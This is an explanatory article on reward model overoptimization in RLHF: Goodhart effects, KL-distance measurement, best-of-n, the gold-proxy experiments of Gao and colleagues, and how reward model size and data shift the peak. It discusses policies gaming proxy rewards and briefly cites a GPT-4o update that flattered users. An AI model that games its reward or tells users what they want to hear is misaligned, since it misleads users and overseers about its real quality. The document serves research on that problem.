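# Reward model size, policy size and overoptimization in reinforcement learning from human feedback

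## What is reward model overoptimization, and how is it measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The language model, called the policy, is then trained to score well under the reward model. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, the policy's score can keep rising after its responses have stopped improving, and often after they have started getting worse. Researchers call this reward model overoptimization.

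Answer length is a familiar example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets, and a reward model trained on such data learns to use length as a proxy for quality. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a policy of 7 billion parameters to answer questions from the WebGPT dataset, and its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). When they grouped the answers by length, reward increases within the groups accounted for only 2% of the total gain. The rest came from the shift to longer answers. The bias can also run in the opposite direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found a length bias in all five reward models they tested, but several of the newer ones give correct answers lower scores for being wordy.

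### How comparisons become a reward

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the recipe to train models to summarize Reddit posts. They sampled pairs of summaries, had labellers pick the better one in each pair, fitted a reward model to the choices, and trained the policy against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

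The reward model is itself a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, converts two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

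Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. Adding 5 to every score would change nothing, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, and comparing the scores of two reward models takes some care.

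The policy then maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how much more likely the new policy is to produce its own responses than the old policy was, on average and on a log scale. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its responses close to those the reward model saw in training.

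Best-of-n sampling optimizes against a reward model without training the policy. It draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This takes n times the computation for every answer, but it works well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that best-of-64 outperformed the reinforcement learning model in the WebGPT project.

### Why score and quality come apart

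In an early study of overoptimization with human judges, Stiennon and colleagues also trained policies under a range of KL penalties and had labellers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference. They attributed this to the reward model's limited capacity and its training on a small number of comparisons over a narrow range of summaries.

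Overoptimization differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy scores well on new prompts too. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert writes that the policy really does improve at the proxy objective, but the proxy was never quite the right metric. Overoptimized models can reach the public. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a reward built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main reward signals, while offline benchmark results looked good.

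This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in work on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses an existing taxonomy of such effects to separate noise from extrapolation. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting high scores then selects partly for high noise, and only a share Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)) of each point gained is real, which is half if the variances are equal. Noise of this kind can slow the rise in true reward but cannot make it fall. Gao and colleagues expect that a fall comes mostly from extrapolation. For example, if longer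 answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may score longer answers higher without limit, and optimization then pushes the policy to lengths where the relation no longer holds.

### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Measuring how reward model size, data or policy size affects overoptimization requires many curves of quality against optimization, and human judgments are too expensive for producing them. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $300 per 1,000 comparisons, and judging a single model on their 805 test instructions cost $242. The resulting win rate had a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points. A modest study with ten reward models, three random seeds for each and twenty points on every curve would need 600 such evaluations, at a cost of about $145,000. The points would still be too noisy to show small differences,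 and halving the standard error would cost four times as much.

Gao and colleagues avoided the bill by taking people out of the experiment. Their design, which much later work has borrowed, goes as follows.

1. Take a large reward model and declare its score to be the truth. This is the gold reward model. Theirs had 6 billion parameters.
2. Sample pairs of responses from the policy and label each pair by the gold score. They made 100,000 comparisons, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and held back a tenth for testing.
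3. Train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those labels. Their proxies ran from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. Optimize the policy against the proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n.
5. Score the resulting responses with both models and plot the two averages against KL distance from the initial policy.

The proxy score represents what a developer sees during training, and the gold score represents what users would get. The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are assumed to be too complex for a finite network to capture, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines the function being studied, $R(K)$, as the average gold reward of the policy that maximizes the proxy within a KL budget $K$, when the proxy is learned from $M$ comparisons. Gao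 and colleagues fitted simple formulas to such curves, and these formulas make it possible to compare reward models of different sizes.

The gold score shows a clean rise and fall only when averaged over many prompts, because results for single prompts are erratic. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the proxy has 12 million parameters and the prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Best-of-10 returns "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returns a muddled sentence about a tornado, which has a far higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returns a pothole, and the gold score rises to 0.55.

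*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) argues that comparing mean scores misses disagreement between the two rewards on the highest-scoring responses, which influence the policy most. It therefore compares the full distributions of the two rewards.

In another variant, Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, then optimized against one and checked with the other. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses two gold models from different model families, whose scores correlate at 0.925, so that a result need not depend on the quirks of one model. A gold model may not be a fair stand-in for people. Dubois and colleagues saw win rates rise and then fall with human labels, but saw no fall when they used a single GPT-4 prompt to label and judge.

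Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, predict human-rated gain directly from human ratings, using a few hundred items that were each rated by several people. Their predictions extend only to a KL distance of 0.10 nats, which is less optimization than picking the better of two responses.

### KL distance and best-of-n

The KL distance on the horizontal axis is measured in nats. If someone samples from the initial policy until a response falls in some chosen set, and keeps that response, the KL distance of this procedure is minus the natural logarithm of the set's probability under the initial policy. One nat therefore corresponds to a set containing 37% of the initial policy's responses, and 10 nats to a set containing about one in 22,000.

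For best-of-n the usual formula is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

and the derivation is short. Rank all possible responses by proxy score and let $u$ be a response's percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1 under the initial policy. Keeping the best of n makes a response at percentile $u$ likelier by a factor of $n u^{n-1}$. The KL distance is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses, $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, and the average of $\log u$ for the largest of n uniform draws is $-1/n$.

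| n | log n | (n−1)/n | KL distance (nats) | d = √KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Increasing the number of samples from 1,000 to 60,000 adds only about 4 nats of KL divergence, so best-of-n can reach only the early part of the curve with a reasonable amount of compute.

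Strictly, the formula is an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) disprove the equality with a model that has two equally likely outputs, in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. At most, best-of-n makes this model always give the better output, so the true KL distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The derivation above assumes that no two samples are ever the same. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. For n = 60,000, that probability must be far below one in 3.6 billion. Paragraph-length answers should normally meet this condition, but one-word answers will not.

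Many plots use d, the square root of the KL divergence, on the horizontal axis. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues saw it grow roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly linearly with training steps.

KL distance is not a sound basis for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. If a reward model's gold score peaks at 5 nats under best-of-n and at 30 under reinforcement learning, that doesn't make the reward model six times safer to use with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning moves much farther from the initial policy to get the same result, roughly ten times as far in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, by Lambert's estimate. Best-of-n only selects among outputs sampled from the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning builds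 on the policy left by the previous step. Some of the resulting drift is also unrelated to reward. For example, a policy that switched from American to British spelling could add many nats of KL distance without changing its proxy or gold score. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that when PPO and best-of-n reached the same average reward, labellers judged the summaries about equally good, although the PPO policy was farther from its starting point.

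When Gao and colleagues used the proxy score itself to measure optimization, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike, though not identical. Reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but later reached a higher peak gold score.

### What "overoptimizes more" can mean

Even within one method, the claim that one setup overoptimizes more than another is ambiguous, because researchers measure overoptimization by at least four different quantities taken from the same pair of curves.

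The **proxy–gold gap** is the amount by which the proxy reward exceeds the gold reward at a given point. It shows how much a developer relying on the reward model would overestimate progress. Wahi (2026) stresses in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the gap also depends on units. For example, a proxy equal to the gold reward plus a constant has a gap everywhere but does no harm, since it ranks every response correctly. Gao and colleagues therefore shift each reward model so that the initial policy averages zero, set the variance of the gold scores to one, and rescale each proxy so that its predicted preferences fit the gold model's on held-out pairs. Even after calibration, the gap can widen while gold reward keeps rising, as it would with pure noise.

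The **KL distance at which gold reward peaks** shows how far a policy can move before further optimization lowers gold reward. This measure doesn't require the proxy and gold rewards to share a scale, but the run must be long enough to contain a peak. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, gold reward did not rise and then fall under best-of-n sampling up to n = 256, a KL distance of about 4.5 nats.

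A developer deciding when to stop training would like to know the **training step at which gold reward peaks**. But that step depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the KL penalty, so two runs can peak at the same KL distance and at very different steps. The measure also doesn't apply to best-of-n sampling, which has no training steps.

The **fall after the peak** is the quality lost by optimizing past the peak, and its size depends on where the experimenter stopped. If one run's gold reward peaks at 4 nats and then falls by 0.1, and another's peaks at 9 nats and then falls by 0.8, the second run overoptimizes later but more severely.

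A finding that larger reward models overoptimize less, or that policy size makes no difference, holds for the measure used and may not hold for another. The KL penalty is an example. Gao and colleagues trained policies under several penalty strengths and found that gold reward depended only on the KL distance reached, whatever the penalty. The penalty therefore did not change the KL distance at which gold reward peaked. But it raised the proxy score at any given KL distance, so it made overoptimization worse as measured by the proxy–gold gap. Measured over training steps, the penalty would have seemed to help, because a strong enough penalty halts the policy before gold reward starts to fall. They caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

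## How does a larger reward model change the outcome?

With a larger reward model, a policy can move farther from its starting point before its true quality begins to fall, and its quality peaks at a higher level. Gao and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of this effect by varying the size of the proxy reward model a thousandfold while holding the policy and the amount of data fixed.

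### The size sweep

The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. The proxy reward models had from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and each learned from 90,000 comparisons labelled by the 6-billion-parameter gold model. Gao and colleagues also trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, but left them out of the published fits because they predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance and did not follow the trend.

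They optimized the policy against each proxy by best-of-n sampling and, separately, by PPO. In each short PPO cycle, the policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes responses that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely. PPO also keeps training stable by limiting how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, but the policy can still drift far from its starting point over many updates. The size sweep used no KL penalty.

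The typical gold reward curve rose and then fell under both methods. With smaller proxies the peak came earlier and was lower.

### Two formulas for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues found that one formula fits the best-of-n curves and a slightly different one fits the reinforcement learning curves. In both, d is the square root of the KL distance:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)$$

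$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises early on, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. The coefficients differ between the two methods and can change with the reward model's size and amount of training data.

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying several on their data and keeping the ones that worked, not by deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula has a known flaw at the start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes the slope, but the formula then extrapolates much worse. They also tried replacing the logarithm with a power of d, which adds a third coefficient. The best fits had exponents close to zero, where a power law behaves almost like a logarithm.

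Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, which gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning the derivative is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d\* = α/β − 1, and therefore

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

(One caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum gold score. By the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

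The two peaks respond very differently to a change in β. The coefficients in this table are invented for illustration.

| Formula | α | β | d at peak | KL at peak (nats) | Gold reward at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.30 | 1.67 | 2.8 | 0.83 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.30 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.25 | 20.1 | 403 | 5.02 |

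Under best-of-n, reducing β by a sixth moves the peak in gold reward from about 43 samples to about 147 and makes it 20% higher. Under reinforcement learning, the same reduction nearly quadruples the KL distance at the peak and makes the peak 62% higher. The effect is larger because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the reinforcement learning peak.

That exponent also makes the peak hard to forecast. If someone estimates β as 0.25 and could be wrong by 5% in either direction, the predicted peak lies anywhere between about 276 and 615 nats. So a formula can closely match the measured part of a curve and still give only a rough idea of when to stop training.

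### How the coefficients change with size

In the best-of-n fits, α and β both change smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the reward model grows. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore changes a coefficient by about the same amount whether it starts from 3 million or from 300 million. In the reinforcement learning fits, α barely depends on reward model size, so Gao and colleagues could hold it constant across all the proxies and vary only β. In both cases, β falls as the reward model grows.

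At d = 1, log d is zero and the formula gives R = α. Because α is the same for every reward model size, all the fitted curves pass through the same point at a KL distance of 1 nat and diverge afterwards. In these fits, the size of the reward model hardly matters at first and matters more the longer training continues. Below 1 nat, log d is negative and the formula gives smaller reward models a slight advantage, which is probably an artefact of the flaw near the origin.

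The logarithmic trend can't continue forever. If β keeps falling by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in reward model size, it will eventually reach zero, where the formulas have no peak. Either the trend flattens before then, or overoptimization would disappear with sufficiently large reward models. The experiments stopped at 3 billion parameters, so they can't show which would happen.

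The reinforcement learning formula also points to a partial substitute for size. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a fresh reward model before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

The last term is the benefit of retraining. It grows with β, so it is largest for small reward models. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.30, splitting the distance d = 10.3 into two rounds raises the final gold reward from 3.09 to 5.24. A reward model with β = 0.25 and no retraining would reach only 4.30 at the same distance. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

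### How well the formulas predict

A good fit to existing data is weak evidence for a formula when researchers can choose its form and adjust two coefficients. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new part of the curve well. They also fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the early part of each run and extrapolated it to the rest, but this is a weaker test because they had already seen complete runs when they chose the formula.

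The proxy scores were much harder to fit. For best-of-n, the proxy score looks roughly linear in d, but a straight line fits poorly because the score bends slightly downwards. Fitting the gold formulas to the proxy scores gave a much lower β, and extrapolations to larger KL distances were systematically too low. The proxy score seems to eventually grow roughly in proportion to d. So the fits can roughly predict where gold reward will peak for a reward model of a given size, but they are less reliable for the proxy–gold gap, which also depends on the proxy score.

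### Is the size effect specific to one family of models?

All the models in the sweep shared the GPT-3 architecture, and the largest proxy was half the size of the gold model. Larger proxies might have done better partly because they resembled the gold model more closely, including in its mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not apply to real preferences because the reward models may be correlated with each other. They also report similar-looking curves on WebGPT's question-answering task.

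*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* repeats the size comparison with open models. It used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, all from the Pythia family. The 7-billion-parameter gold reward model came from AlpacaFarm. The best-of-n curves, averaged over five random seeds, showed a similar size trend. But with clean labels and at most 12,500 samples, the researchers found overoptimization hard to see, so they flipped 25% of the preference labels to make it visible. The replication supports the direction of the size effect, though with noisier labels than in the original study.

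In those experiments, the policy improved more slowly under PPO against the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, so the experimenters trained the policy for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000. A comparison at a fixed step count would have stopped the run with the larger reward model at an earlier point on its curve. Among five 44-million-parameter reward models trained on identical data, some were overoptimized under best-of-n and others were not, so with only one reward model per size, random variation could easily look like an effect of size.

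*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that larger size also helps when the reward model is generative, meaning that it judges responses by writing a verdict.

The evidence for the exact formulas is weaker than the evidence for the size effect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters under seven KL budgets and measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement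 learning formula. The data are too noisy to tell the two shapes apart. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately and the largest one much less, but in these methods a single network serves as both policy and implicit reward model, so the result can't separate the effects of policy size and reward model size.

### Why the curve starts as a straight line in d

Later theory explains part of the shape. Choi and colleagues consider an idealized form of optimization that multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{tr}$, where r is its proxy score and t is the strength of optimization. This is exactly what maximizing reward under a KL penalty would produce if the policy could represent any distribution. For small t, the average gold reward rises by t times the covariance of gold and proxy scores, while the KL distance grows as t² times half the variance of the proxy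 scores. Eliminating t leaves

$$R(d) \approx \sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma_{\text{gold}}\,d$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores and σ is the standard deviation of the gold score. If the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, a perfect proxy gives an initial slope of 1.41, and a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 gives half that.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives the same upper limit in a different way. If the gold rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy within a KL budget of K can gain more than σ√(2K), however good its reward model. The amount of preference data sets a second limit, which can be the tighter one when K is large.

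Choi and colleagues also derive the next term, proportional to d², which gives the best-of-n formula its shape. If Z is the proxy score in standard deviations from its mean and J is the gold score minus its mean, the coefficient of d² is

$$B = \mathbb{E}[JZ^2] - \tfrac{2}{3}\,\mathbb{E}[JZ]\,\mathbb{E}[Z^3]$$

and −B plays the part of β. This makes the best-of-n formula look less mysterious, since almost any smooth curve resembles a parabola near its starting point. It doesn't explain why the formula still works at 10 nats. Choi and colleagues tested their approximation mainly up to 0.10 nats, and they warn that a negative B signals diminishing gains and does not predict an eventual fall.

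Real training may also gain less than idealized optimization. With a second reward model as the reference, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with DPO gained about half of what idealized optimization would have achieved at the same KL distance. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning needs far more KL distance than best-of-n to achieve the same result.

### Noise, extrapolation and the two coefficients

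Gao and colleagues connect α and β to two kinds of Goodhart effect. Regressional Goodhart is the selection for noise described in the previous section. With normally distributed true reward X and independent normal noise Z, the expected true reward of a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=\hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x}-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

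If the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, the fraction is 0.75, and a response that scores 2 points above average has a true reward 1.5 points above average. The formula also holds approximately when the noise is not normal but stays within a narrow range. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, so Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between its slope and α as the amount lost to noise.

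"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes β mainly to extrapolation errors, or extremal Goodhart. If this is right, β falls with size because larger reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses.

The result of Choi and colleagues supports reading α as reflecting the effect of noise in the case of best-of-n. With independent noise, the square of the correlation ρ equals the variance fraction in the formula above, so more noise means a lower initial slope. This reading is shakier for reinforcement learning, where α is the gold reward at a KL distance of 1 nat. Measuring KL divergence in bits would give a different α for the same curve, so α cannot cleanly isolate the effect of noise.

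β isn't purely a measure of reward model error either. If the proxy equals the gold reward exactly, the formula for B reduces to a third of the gold reward's skewness times its standard deviation. When a few responses are terrible and most are close to the best possible, the skewness is negative and the curve bends downwards, although the reward model is perfect. Some of β may therefore be ordinary diminishing returns. A perfect proxy could never make gold reward fall, though, and the measured curves do fall.

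Noise alone cannot cause the fall in true reward if it is normally distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the analysis to other distributions. If the error is independent of true reward and light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, gradually relaxing the KL penalty can raise true reward without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, extreme proxy scores come mostly from extreme errors, so the average true reward returns to its starting level as selection for high proxy scores becomes stricter. A KL penalty may not prevent this, because a policy can reach an enormous average proxy reward by very rarely producing extreme responses, which barely increases its KL distance.

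So independent noise could in principle produce a rise followed by a fall, but two things count against it as the main explanation. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found them mostly consistent with light tails. Independent noise also can't push the average true reward below its starting level, because selecting for a high total of true reward and noise never favours low true reward. Both fitted formulas fall below zero, the starting level, if optimization continues past twice the peak distance for best-of-n or about 2.7 times that distance for reinforcement learning. Gold reward below its starting level would be strong evidence of errors that grow worse as the policy moves.

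*Chasing the Tail* (2025) examines which errors are harmful by modeling the proxy score as a distorted version of the gold score and varying where the distortion occurs. A proxy that scores the best responses wrongly looks acceptable at small KL distances, but the policy's win rate collapses as the distance grows. Training still works if the proxy ranks the high-quality responses accurately, even when it ranks the worst ones in reverse order. If the same holds in the size sweep, larger reward models have a lower β because they are better at telling good responses from excellent ones. Nobody has checked this directly on Gao and colleagues' proxies.

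### Can a KL penalty do the same job?

A larger reward model raises the peak gold reward. Penalizing KL distance did not do this in experiments by Gao and colleagues, which used a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. Gold reward depended only on the KL distance reached, so the penalty acted like early stopping and could only halt the policy at some point on the same curve of gold reward against KL distance.

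If that is right, for a given length of training there should be a best penalty strength that stops the policy near the peak. The policy would go past the peak with a weaker penalty and stop before it with a stronger one. The human ratings in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the source of the gold reward model and the experimental setup, follow this pattern. They were best with a penalty coefficient of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a penalty of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization against a single reward model but significantly reduced performance, as it would if the policy had stopped before the peak.

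A larger reward model should also need a weaker penalty, since gold reward peaks farther from the initial policy. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, both trained on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, and reports that the larger one worked well with weaker penalties. Under best-of-16, the larger model raised the average benchmark score by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. After PPO, the average scores were nearly the same, at 62.8 with the larger model and 62.2 with the smaller. The benchmarks don't measure gold reward, so they don't show where it peaked.

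To show that a KL penalty does more than early stopping, an experiment has to compare gold reward at equal KL distance. Several later experiments only appear to contradict the early-stopping result. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), for instance, finds that with an ordinary reward model, a policy trained with a KL penalty performs much better than one trained without it, but early stopping would improve the final policy too.

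*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) plots gold reward against KL distance for a range of KL penalties on a 1-billion-parameter policy. Stronger penalties kept the policy at lower KL distances. A different method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, reached a higher peak gold reward than any of the penalties, at a moderate KL distance. The paper attributes this to the method's control over the direction in which the policy moves, since a KL penalty controls only the distance.

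The harder case for the early-stopping view comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

That paper compares two ways of gradually loosening the constraint. One lowers the penalty coefficient in stages and always measures distance from the original policy. The other keeps the coefficient fixed but periodically resets the reference to a recent policy. In theory both lead to the same optimal policy at every stage, but the lowered coefficient gave higher gold reward than a fixed one without resets, and the resets did better still. The outcome can therefore depend on the route a policy takes as well as how far it moves. According to the paper, resets help because they hold the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable.

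Gao and colleagues also noticed that PPO's limit on each update, which slows the growth of KL distance as an explicit penalty does, seemed to cause less overoptimization than the penalty. They did not know why. They kept mostly default PPO settings, but such choices can matter a lot. In *ODIN* (2024), for example, the KL penalty made little further difference once the experimenters capped the reward that any single response could earn.

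## How does more preference data change the outcome?

Training a reward model on more comparisons, like making it larger, raises gold reward and reduces overoptimization, but the gains shrink quickly as the dataset grows. The outcome also depends on which responses people compare and how carefully they judge them.

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data for a 12-million-parameter reward model, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. For best-of-n, they also tried every combination of reward model size and dataset size. Overall, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization.

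### A threshold near 2,000 comparisons

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. A reward model that always gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686, while training on 8,000 reduced it to 0.655.

Reward models trained on small datasets did worse because they had too little information, not because they received fewer training updates. Gao and colleagues tested this by making four passes over 2,000 comparisons, which takes as many updates as one pass over 8,000. The loss was 0.684 and the gold score did not change at all, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons did substantially better.

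Larger reward models did not pass the threshold much earlier than small ones, although they generally improved faster after it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be an artefact of the setup. The threshold of 2,000 is probably not universal. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, reward models of 70 million parameters learned from comparisons on only 1,000 instructions, and the policy's gold reward did not turn negative until about 200 nats.

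The coefficients α and β change smoothly with reward model size but show no clean trend with dataset size, so a developer can't use the fitted curves to predict how far another 10,000 comparisons would move the peak.

### Does equal loss mean equal robustness?

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. If so, developers could use more comparisons to make up for fewer parameters, or the reverse, and could judge a reward model's robustness before training any policy on it. They plotted validation loss against the gold score at best-of-1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for the idea.

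The validation comparisons come from the initial policy, so two reward models could have similar validation losses and still differ badly on the responses that a heavily optimized policy produces. Best-of-1,000 results don't rule this out, because best-of-1,000 is only 5.9 nats from the initial policy, far less than a long reinforcement learning run covers.

### A bound that combines data and distance

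*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* asks how much gold reward a given number of comparisons can support, however anyone turns them into a reward model. Its answer comes from a deliberately simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, and each has its own gold reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution. A prompt makes a random subset of the pool admissible as answers. The initial policy picks among the admissible responses without knowing anything about their rewards, while the optimized policy sees the comparison data before it picks. The gain then satisfies

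$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where

- Δ is the optimized policy's average gold reward minus the initial policy's;
- σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across responses;
- K is the KL budget, the largest average KL distance allowed from the initial policy, in nats;
- M is the number of comparisons;
- p is the probability that a given response is admissible for a given prompt.

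The term with K comes from the limited distance. Under the initial policy, the chosen response's reward R is normal with mean μ, so for any positive number t the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. A standard inequality limits how much an average can rise when the distribution moves by K nats:

$$t\,\Delta \;\le\; K + \log \mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big] \;\le\; K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

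Here $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average under the initial policy. Dividing by t and choosing the best value, t = √(2K)/σ, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The term with M comes from counting responses. A set of M comparisons contains at most 2M different responses. The data carry no information about any other response, so picking one of those yields μ on average. The policy can do no better than pick the highest-reward response that is both admissible and in the data, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Let Z be that response's reward minus μ, or zero if there is nothing above μ to pick. The exponential of a maximum is never more than the sum of the exponentials, so

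$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \;\le\; 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \;\le\; (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

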